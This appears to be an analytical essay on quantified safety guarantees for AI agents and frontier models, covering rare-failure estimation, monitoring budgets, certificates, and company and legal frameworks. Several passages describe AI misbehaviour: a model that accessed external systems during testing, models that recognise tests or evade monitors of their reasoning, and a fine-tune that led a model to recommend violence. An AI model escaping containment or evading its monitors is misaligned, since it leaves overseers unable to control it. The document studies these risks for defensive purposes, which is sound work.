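A developer can calculate how likely a language model was to produce any particular answer, which is evidence that an aircraft does not provide. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to estimate risks that no test has yet revealed. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model responds in a specified harmful way, even if it has not yet done so. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten queries with the highest scores. When they plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, the points lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

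In one comparison, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72 per cent did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but an upper limit that is too low a third of the time cannot support a guarantee at 95 per cent confidence. They tested forecasts for sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, and assumed that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Users who change their approach when the model refuses would break that assumption.

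Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. They use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model. The original model's rate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They measured rates of about this size with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

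Their results also show that testing each query only once can miss most failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when each was tried 10,000 times. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request sometimes changed the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

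Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by adjusting the model's weights until the event becomes common. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, whose probabilities they could establish independently. For one family of events rarer than 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the training of the altered model. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, estimates using 128 samples came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95 per cent of repeated runs, on average.

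This is the best evidence so far that developers can measure one-in-a-billion failures without billions of trials. Its main weakness is that the altered model may rarely or never sample some of the ways the event can happen. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the sample may not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues could detect such errors because they knew the right answers. The largest model they tested has about 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate is for a fixed input. For the office agent, a vendor would also need to know how often each kind of request occurs and define precisely what counts as a wrong edit.

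### What Waymo's miles establish

Driverless cars have a long record of real use that their operators can compare with human driving. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by the company's September 2026 analysis, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), which implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

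Chance cannot explain a difference that large. But the human figure may not be a fair benchmark, because companies report driverless crashes under different rules from those for ordinary drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. The institute's study counts a different kind of crash, so its percentage need not match Waymo's, but it supports the same conclusion.

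The record also supports an absolute limit on the rate of injury crashes. About 185 crashes in 271 million miles is 0.68 per million miles, and at 95 per cent confidence the underlying rate is below about 0.8. This limit applies only to driving like that in the record, and analysts have objected that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The total also combines successive software versions, so it does not establish the rate for the current version.

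Deaths are much harder to bound. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had been in 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but this category combines deaths with far more common injuries. Even if the cars had driven all 271 million miles without a fatal crash, the zero-failure rule would support a limit of only 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for all driving in the United States. Showing a rate 80 per cent below that average would take more than a billion miles without a fatal crash. Establishing the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 90 billion such miles at an average of 30 miles per hour, over 300 times the present total.

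Waymo has good evidence that its service causes fewer injuries than the drivers it replaces, and this may be what a city most needs to know before allowing the service. A guarantee that tolerates only a very small probability ε of fatal crashes would need a different kind of evidence.

### Who chooses the number

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ is easier to judge when multiplied by the exposure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider this a reasonable requirement because an aircraft has many critical systems. For a chatbot with a billion conversations a day, the same 10 per cent chance over 30 years gives a limit of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per conversation. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 900 years of the chatbot's entire traffic.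 This would be the equivalent standard for a failure as grave as a plane crash, though nobody should demand it for a rude reply.

Levy and Perl argue that a public authority must choose the tolerated failure probability, because it reflects how much harm society will accept, which engineers cannot derive from the system. They compare it to a speed limit, where society implicitly accepts some deaths in return for faster travel. In their view, no major AI framework, including the EU's AI Act and the US government's voluntary risk framework, has set such a figure. They call for public deliberation to agree on the figures, which bodies such as ISO would then turn into technical standards. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice instead leaves AI companies to define their own levels of acceptable risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. This is easier to apply, but it lets the company that profits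 from a release decide how much risk is acceptable.

An authority can also set the limit relative to whatever the system replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. British safety practice also requires risks to be kept as low as reasonably practicable, so meeting a fixed limit may not be enough if the risk could easily be reduced further. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability helps show whether a system meets this requirement, but doubts that it is always practical.

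The main objection to all these proposals is that numbers for unprecedented harms are guesses. There is no record of AI-caused global catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and a figure such as 10⁻⁶ per year can make an opinion look like a measurement. Levy and Perl acknowledge part of the problem, noting that AI is moving into work that used to depend on human instinct, such as emergency response, where there is no accident record or agreement on acceptable failure rates.

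I think the objection is right about estimates but weaker against tolerances. A society can decide to accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster each year without knowing whether any system meets that limit. The mistake is to certify a system against the limit when the only evidence is a guess. An authority could instead set ε for an earlier event that testers can count, such as an agent getting around a permission check. Test evidence would then support a guarantee about that event, but the probability that it leads to disaster would still be a matter of judgement.

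## Two complete guarantees worked through

Regulators have already filled in most of the five parts for one kind of AI system, software that diagnoses disease without a doctor. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, on 11 April 2018. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose vision each year. Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye. Software on a remote server then refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another test in 12 months, or reports that the photographs are not good enough.

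### The guarantee behind IDx-DR

Most of the details come from Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a consultancy's copy of the FDA's authorisation summary. The rest come from the federal rule for such devices (21 CFR 886.1100, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*) and from the company-funded trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

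| Part | What the public record specifies | What a full guarantee would add |
|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Missing a case of more than mild retinopathy, or referring a patient who does not have it | A separate limit for disease that threatens sight |
| Certified class, C | Software version 2.0.0 with one camera, the Topcon NW400 | A hash of the software |
| Operating envelope, E | Adults with diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms, in primary care | A check that each patient qualifies |
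| Monitoring regime, M | An automatic check of every set of photographs | A check on the accuracy of results in everyday use |
| Permitted transformations, T | Changes too small to affect safety or effectiveness significantly, under a protocol the company must write | A published figure for "significantly" |
| Tolerated failure probability, ε | Measured error rates with confidence intervals | A maximum error rate that the device must not exceed |

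The image check is the strongest part of the monitoring. Separate detectors examine the visible area of the retina, the focus, the colour balance and the exposure, and the operator learns within seconds whether to try again. In the trial, operators who failed three times widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and made up to three more attempts. Of the 852 patients whose eyes experts had also graded, 819 (96.1 per cent) got a result. Ten of the other 33 had the disease, so treating "no result" as a negative result would have been dangerous. The labelling tells clinics to retest or refer patients without a result immediately.

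No comparable check covers the patient's eligibility. The trial excluded people with blurred vision or earlier laser treatment of the retina, but the software receives only the photographs, so the clinic has to ask patients about both.

The trial does not quite supply a tolerated failure probability. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5 per cent. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7 per cent (88.3 to 92.7).

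The designers set a target of 85 per cent sensitivity. The estimate is above it, but the confidence interval extends below it. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. It therefore tested a guarantee that the software misses at most one case in four, and its results support a stricter limit of about 18 per cent. Forty patients had no complete expert grading. Even if every one of those gradings had contradicted the software, the sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

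A limit this loose can still be reasonable, given what the device replaces. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. The software found 37 of the 38 sight-threatening cases, although with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 86 per cent.

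Here too, the failure rate depends on the unit of exposure. The software missed one in eight patients with the disease, or one in 33 of all patients who got a result. The trial deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes. Of the 500 patients it recruited in the ordinary way, 97 had the disease. At the same miss rate, the software would miss about one case per 41 of these patients.

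An almost identical version had achieved 97 per cent sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity partly to a stricter comparison, in which experts graded wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by professional photographers. The clinic staff had only four hours' training. A guarantee based on the laboratory figure would have been false in the clinics.

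The biggest gap is in monitoring after release. When the software misses a case, the clinic's log shows the same result as for a healthy patient. The FDA reasoned that retinopathy develops slowly, so later tests give further chances to find it. But in a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and 23 of the 24 got the same result whenever a result was available. An immediate retest would therefore probably repeat a miss, and a later one helps mainly because the disease has progressed.

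### How the device changed

The company has cleared two sets of changes with the FDA since 2018. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2021) describes the first, which put step-by-step instructions on the screen and updated all the software components. The company ran no new clinical trial, and the FDA accepted the original one as evidence of accuracy. For new evidence, the company verified and validated the software and tested whether beginners could still take good photographs.

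The second replaced the image-quality check. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), the company ran the new version on photographs from 850 participants in the original trial. Compared with the old version, sensitivity rose from 87.4 to 87.7 per cent and specificity from 89.5 to 90.1 per cent. The share of patients with a result fell from 96.4 to 95.2 per cent.

This way of recertifying a monitor saved work, because the photographs and the experts' gradings were still valid. But the original operators had retaken photographs when the old check prompted them to, and the archive cannot show how they would have responded to the new check.

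The same record shows why a hash is useful. It gives the previous version of the clinic's software as 3.3.0 in one place and 3.2.0 in another. The company may have released 3.3.0 between the two clearances as a minor change, but a reader cannot tell from the version numbers which version the evidence describes.

The device is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. Its successor, LumineticsGo, uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. Old photographs could not show how well LumineticsGo works, so the company recruited new patients at eight clinics in 2023, as *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports. Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorisations up to July 2026, and LumineticsGo is not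 among them.

### A guarantee for a database agent

A guarantee for a language-model agent can specify all five parts, at least on paper. Suppose a public library uses an agent to update its loans database. This agent may make up to 50 tool calls per episode, and its tolerated failure probability is ε = 0.001 per episode. Both limits are higher than the office agent's.

- Failure condition: an episode ends with a saved change to a loan record that the request did not cover.
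- Certified class: the tested model, tools and settings, with the tested instructions or a version that differs only in spelling.
- Operating envelope: requests in English from the library's 30 staff, permission to edit loan records but not delete them, and at most 50 tool calls.
- Monitoring regime: a gate scores each edit before the database saves it, and separate detectors check each request. After an alarm, the database undoes the episode's edits and a librarian takes over.
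- Permitted transformations: up to ten spelling corrections to the instructions, each of which a program checks first.

The library divides ε among three ways to fail. The largest share, 0.0005, is for violations that the gate misses. By the per-step bound, the gate may miss at most one violation in 100,000, since 50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005. A share of 0.0003 covers episodes that leave the envelope undetected, for example if 1 per cent of requests fall outside it and the detectors miss 3 per cent of those. The remaining 0.0002, or 0.00002 for each of the ten changes, covers the chance that the program wrongly admits one, such as a "correction" from "now" to "not" that reverses an instruction.

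Every failure must involve at least one of these events, so

Pr[failure] ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0003 + 0.0002 = 0.001.

Correlation between the three kinds of error cannot raise the total above the sum of their separate bounds, because it changes only how much the affected groups overlap. Suppose a million libraries each run one episode. On average, at most 500 have a missed violation, 300 an undetected departure and 200 a wrongly admitted change. If no library has more than one of these errors, at most 1,000 libraries are affected on average. Any overlap makes the number of affected libraries smaller than the sum of the three groups.

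The library therefore doesn't need to assume independence, an assumption that fails for stacked monitors. Assuming it would lower the total only from 0.001 to 0.0009997.

The addition relies on the list of causes being complete. If the database sometimes fails to undo edits after an alarm, that failure needs its own share of the tolerated failure probability. The figure also doesn't show that failures can cluster, since a wrongly admitted change could damage records in every later episode until somebody notices.

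Confidence levels need the same treatment. If the library is 95 per cent confident in each of the three limits, it can be only 85 per cent confident that all three hold. To be 95 per cent confident overall, it can require about 98.3 per cent confidence in each limit. By the zero-failure rule, testers must then show the gate about 410,000 example violations, and the gate must catch them all. Testing the whole agent directly against ε would take only about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

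The direct test takes far less work than the budget and would be the better choice for an agent that never changes. But it produces a single result about one configuration, and most changes to the agent make that result obsolete. With the budget, the library can keep part of its evidence after a change.

### Changing one part at a time

Suppose the library raises the limit to 100 tool calls. At the same miss rate per call, the gate's share doubles to 0.001 and the total rises to 0.0015. The agent may still fail less than once in 1,000 episodes, but the evidence no longer shows this, so the guarantee is void.

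The library could halve the gate's miss rate, but that would require twice as many examples. It could also split each long task into two episodes of 50 calls. Every episode would then meet the limit, but a task that needs two episodes could fail with probability up to 0.002.

Next, suppose the agent gains a tool for emailing members. The gate's examples are still good evidence about edits to loan records, as long as the agent's wrong edits look the same as before. They are no evidence about emails, which the failure condition does not mention. The detectors still work on staff requests, but replies from members would bring in text that the detectors have not been tested on. The fallback does not work for emails, since the database cannot undo them. The library needs a wider failure condition and a new share of the budget before it turns the tool on.

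If the library replaces the gate, the old gate's measured miss rate no longer applies. The library can measure the new gate's miss rate on the same labelled examples, much as the makers of IDx-DR reused their photographs, provided the new gate's developers have not trained or tuned it on those examples. Recorded episodes are less useful because the new gate would have blocked different edits, and the agent would then have acted differently. The evidence for the other two shares still holds if the detectors and the spelling check run on separate software.

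Fine-tuning the model takes the system out of the certified class, so results from whole episodes no longer count. The database still refuses deletions, whatever the model does. The gate's miss rate carries over only if the new model's wrong edits resemble the old ones, and the library has to collect new wrong edits to check this. The detectors' miss rate still holds because they examine requests, not the model. Their share of the budget may still grow, because staff who like the new version may start giving it unusual work. If 2 per cent of requests fall outside the envelope instead of 1 per cent, that share doubles to 0.0006 and the total reaches 0.0013.

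Repeating the old tests on the fine-tuned model is necessary but can miss a hidden change. Shakhovska and colleagues show that the theorem about two models with identical test results also holds approximately when the feature that separates them is merely rare in the tests. They suggest that when customers cannot inspect a model's internals, someone who can should do so, for instance through an audit at the vendor.

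### Connecting two components

Suppose the library adds a second program, a reader, that turns members' emails into structured requests for the agent. Engineers can combine the two with assume-guarantee contracts, which specify what each component must do and under what assumptions. If the email is in English, the reader must name the right loan record, with a failure probability of at most 0.0004. If the request is right, the agent must change only what the request covers, with a failure probability of at most 0.001. Adding these limits, as before, gives a failure probability of at most 0.0014 for the combined system. The agent's limit must hold for the requests that the reader produces, which may differ from those that staff typed in the tests.

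*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three contracts, in which each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the request and the rules, and rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements.

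The probability that all three promises hold is the product of their probabilities, if each is conditional on the earlier promises holding. If engineers know only the separate probabilities, the probability that all three hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. With 0.999 for each promise, both methods give about 0.997. With 0.6 for each, the lower bound is −0.2, which rules nothing out. Current agents may be closer to the 0.6 case, since Bensalem and colleagues report that none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 per cent on the AgentSafetyBench benchmark.

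They argue that any safe design needs at least three layers, because the facts become available at three different times. I find this a persuasive case for checking at several stages, but a less persuasive one for exactly three, since a database agent has no movements to control. Their design sends a failed plan back to the first layer for revision. Each revised plan can fail again, so a limit for the whole task has to account for the number of plans.

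Sometimes two components' guarantees depend on each other. Suppose the agent and the database together keep a count of each member's loans. The agent is guaranteed to write the right count if it reads the right count, and the database is guaranteed to return the right count if the last one written was right. Each guarantee depends only on an earlier step, so the reasoning isn't circular. If a librarian checks the starting count, both guarantees hold at the first exchange, then at the second, and so on. If the starting count has a 0.0001 chance of being wrong and each component has a 0.00001 chance of making an error in each exchange, the chance of a wrong count after 25 exchanges is at most 0.0001 + 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0006.

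The reasoning fails if nothing supports the first step. Suppose the agent's maker promises that no edit takes effect without the user's confirmation, provided the gate blocks unconfirmed edits. The gate's maker promises the same result, provided the agent sends only confirmed edits. Both promises are true, but if the agent never asks the user and the gate never checks, neither condition is met and unconfirmed edits enter the database. Separate tests would probably miss this, because each maker would test with a well-behaved version of the other component. The library can remove this circular dependence by making one promise unconditional, for example by having the gate obtain the confirmation itself.

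### The certificate as a record

A certificate has to record all this in a form others can check. AccessGUDID's *IDx-DR* (2022), an entry in a US government database, links the device's product number to its June 2022 clearance. The entry identifies the product but can't replace a hash. FDA clearances also have no expiry date.

Two proposals from 2026 would let software read the certificate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes a licence to use a system for a particular purpose in a particular jurisdiction. Eslamimehr proposes a signed release manifest, which a developer's own controls can enforce. The table compares both with a certificate for the library's agent.

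| Field | Library's agent | Saparning's licence | Eslamimehr's manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hashes of the agent, gate and detectors | Identifier for the deployment | The release, including its model, instructions and tools |
| Limits | The failure condition, the five parts and the confidence level | Scope of use, policy version and any conditions | Access controls and a threshold for each area of risk |
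| Evidence | Test results for each share of the budget | Hash of an audit package | Capability tests and unresolved findings |
| Expiry | One year or the tenth change, whichever comes first | A date | A date |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An unrecorded change, too many failures in audits, departures above 1 per cent, or a false assumption | Serious incidents, drift in the model or changes in regulation | A breach, which triggers restriction, isolation or rollback |

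Saparning's licence depends on five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. The authority approves a system only if every score reaches its threshold, and for safety-critical uses the lower end of each confidence interval must reach it too. A system with no working off switch therefore can't make up for it with good scores elsewhere. But a control score of 85 doesn't translate into failures per episode, so the licence can't specify ε, the tolerated failure probability. The rule also works only if a high risk score means low risk, and Saparning defines the score the other way round.

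Eslamimehr's manifest is closer to an engineering guarantee. It must include evidence of how often different detectors miss the same violations, and a buyer can see from its list of unresolved findings which problems the developer knew about at release. The developer also declares a tolerance s for differences between test conditions and real use. The calculated risk is (1 − s) times the expected loss plus s times the worst possible loss. If the expected loss is 0.001 and the worst is 1, a tolerance of 1 per cent raises the risk to about 0.011, eleven times as high. This formula is suitably cautious, but it gives developers a reason to declare a small tolerance, so someone else should check the figure.

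Both formats use cryptography to reveal whether anyone has altered the evidence since it was signed, but this doesn't show whether the test itself was any good. Saparning also proposes a public register of suspensions and withdrawals, so that regulators, insurers and operators all see the same status. Withdrawing a certificate protects the library's members only if something then stops the agent. The server could look up the certificate before each episode and start the episode only if it is valid. If the server cannot reach the register, it should treat the certificate as suspended, which is acceptable here because librarians can update the loans by hand.

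## How far current safety cases and laws fill in the five parts

The documents that now govern frontier AI models are much less complete than the certificate for the library's agent. Most describe the harm they are meant to prevent and the models they apply to, but few specify which changes to a model are permitted, and hardly any set a maximum probability of failure.

Most of the company documents borrow from the safety case, which also features in international research agendas (Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed using safety cases to decide whether to train and deploy advanced AI, and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could do harm, or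 that credible AI advisers vouch for it. An inability argument needs little monitoring, but it fails once the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer must then rely on controls, which makes the operating envelope (E) and the monitoring regime (M) far more important.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written down

OpenAI's recent documents followed a containment failure. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores.

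On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

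卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes what the documents should cover. The training team checks its data and scoring for flaws that would reward bad behaviour, and looks for signs that the model recognises tests and adjusts to them. Engineers harden the sandbox and the computers that run it, and keep tamper-proof records of what the agents do. Monitors must catch a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a security hole, the company must start a procedure for pausing every affected run.

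A training run is hard to treat as a certified class, because every update to the weights produces a new model. A safety case for the run has to cover thousands of models that do not exist when somebody signs it. This works only if the argument rests mainly on the sandbox and the monitors, as in Moon and Varshney's containment proof, and hardly at all on the model's behaviour. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under its guidelines, OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output and remove its effects if necessary. A model that has learned from such output may need new evidence, even if nobody has changed its weights since it passed its tests.

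In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models are trained without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

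A monitoring regime needs details like the 35-second figure, because outsiders can test them. In the 35 seconds before the fallback takes effect, an agent that makes one tool call every two seconds could make 17 more calls, and a run with 1,000 such agents could make 17,000. The 35 seconds start when a person or system gives the instruction, so the sandbox also has to hold during the time needed to notice the problem and decide to stop.

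OpenAI wrote a third document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over the model. Its approach to a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, is still exploratory. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

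OpenAI's framework treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the decision rests on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Two reviewers could study the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the rule provides no way to determine which of them is wrong.

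A model in the second tier for loss of control can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its written reasoning. A guarantee for such a model therefore cannot depend on the same monitors or on clean results from the same evaluations. The developer would have to rely on restrictions that work whether or not anyone detects the misbehaviour, such as running the model on a machine with no network cable.

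Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) works similarly. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch and, for some levels concerning AI research, before large-scale internal use as well. A later version of a model gets a new risk assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This is a weak rule about permitted transformations, because a model can become dangerous without meeting either condition. For example, fine-tuning made GPT-4o recommend violence without adding a capability that would clearly trigger a new assessment.

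The table compares these company documents with the five parts. It combines OpenAI's September guidelines with its November account because both describe safeguards during development.

| Part | OpenAI's development safeguards | OpenAI's governance framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Mentioned: "misalignment incidents" | Specified: "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" of damage in one incident | Mentioned: severe harm |
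| Certified class, C | Mentioned: "any frontier reinforcement learning training run" | Mentioned: "covered models", as two laws define them | Mentioned: models at a Critical Capability Level |
| Operating envelope, E | Specified for training: a sandbox without internet access | Mentioned: the model's "release and distribution strategy" | Mentioned: external launch or large-scale internal use |
| Monitoring regime, M | Specified: an unanswered priority alert pauses the run | Mentioned: "automated detection, human review, and investigations" | Mentioned: automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
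| Permitted transformations, T | Mentioned: a new problem can suspend the safety case | Mentioned: conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold" | Mentioned: new capabilities or materially better performance require reassessment |
| Tolerated failure probability, ε | Absent from 卜's account | Mentioned: "scale and probability of harm", without a maximum | Mentioned: an acceptable level of risk, without a figure |

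OpenAI's development safeguards are the most specific about the sandbox and the alarms, which its engineers control directly. The company's governance framework is the most specific about the harm, probably because its definition of harm comes largely from a statute.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's framework uses the same numbers, but for harm to people it mentions only deaths. An incident that killed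 ten people and seriously injured 45 would therefore meet the law's casualty threshold but not the framework's, although OpenAI also promises in the framework to manage catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and decides whether a model is ready. The company must also publish a report on a new model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments, before or when it releases the model. The law does not set a limit on how high the risk can be.

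The law lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A company that promises to stop a misbehaving model within 35 seconds violates its framework if it takes 36, while a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only an "appropriate" response.

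The EU Code's safety chapter goes further in asking for an argument. A company that signs it must identify its model's risks, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and justify to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. (OpenAI's framework repeats this last requirement almost word for word.) If the company later has good reason to think the justification has failed, it must update its report. Companies can do less for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer.

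| Part | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Mentioned: four named risks, including "loss of control" | Specified: "catastrophic risk", with thresholds for casualties and damage |
| Certified class, C | Mentioned: models with "systemic risk" | Mentioned: a "frontier model", trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Operating envelope, E | Mentioned: how the company expects people to use the model | Mentioned: intended uses and general restrictions on use |
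| Monitoring regime, M | Mentioned: "post-market monitoring", with methods left to the company | Mentioned: a duty to report each "critical safety incident" |
| Permitted transformations, T | Mentioned: "reasonably foreseeable conditions" that would defeat the justification | Mentioned: a "substantially modified" model needs a new report |
| Tolerated failure probability, ε | Mentioned: the company estimates probabilities and sets its own limits | Absent: the company sets its own capability thresholds |

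Neither text defines a certified class in the sense used here, although both define precisely which models they apply to. SB 53 applies to a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and requires its developer to assess it. Reaching that threshold is a reason to look for danger, but it is no evidence that the model is safe. Similarly, a company that writes "this framework covers all our frontier models" has only stated which models its framework applies to. The certified class would be the smaller set of exact versions for which the company has completed the safety argument.

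Both texts also leave much of the decision about changes to the developer. SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Most fine-tuning falls below the EU's computing-power threshold for modifications by other companies, so a firm could fine-tune a model many times without triggering either rule.

The deadlines in both texts are for reporting harm. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These reports help regulators and other companies learn from a failure, but they arrive far too late to serve as a monitoring regime for the model that caused it.

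### Writing a claim that somebody can check

Researchers have tried to give safety cases a more precise form. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published a catalogue that distinguishes several kinds of claim. These differ mainly in which of the five parts they fill in.

An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, such as summarising documents inside a company, while a marginal claim is only that it is at least as safe as something else, such as the previous version. A marginal claim is easier to support because the developer can run the same tests on both systems. But if nobody has shown that the comparison system is safe, showing that the new one is at least as safe puts no upper limit on harm.

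A constrained claim covers safety only under certain conditions, for example text requests from authorised employees. An envelope-constrained claim also covers what happens when those conditions fail. In the catalogue's example, a system is safe as long as it stays within a validated envelope and "transitions to a safe state when out-of-envelope behaviour is detected", perhaps by halting or handing over to a person.

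An envelope-constrained claim therefore fills in E and part of M. The words "is detected" don't specify how reliable the detector must be, so the claim can be true of a system whose detector never fires. The library dealt with this by giving undetected departures their own share of the failure probability, 0.0003. Without such a figure, a reader cannot tell whether the detector misses 3 per cent of departures or 90 per cent.

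The catalogue's last group of claims rests on what a system cannot do. Lee and colleagues distinguish between limits that outside software imposes, such as a ban on unapproved tools, and limits inside the model, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests. Even a refusal counts as an outside limit if a separate filter produces it. This distinction helps show which evidence still holds after a system is changed. After fine-tuning, the tool ban still applies, but the trained refusals may have disappeared, as in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

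The catalogue draws on 112 earlier studies that Lee and colleagues collected in August 2025. They found that comparative claims often lacked a numerical threshold or a limit on failures, and that many cases did not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and action after release. Lee and colleagues' templates therefore require an author to declare the comparison or threshold, the standards for evidence, and the events that require a reassessment.

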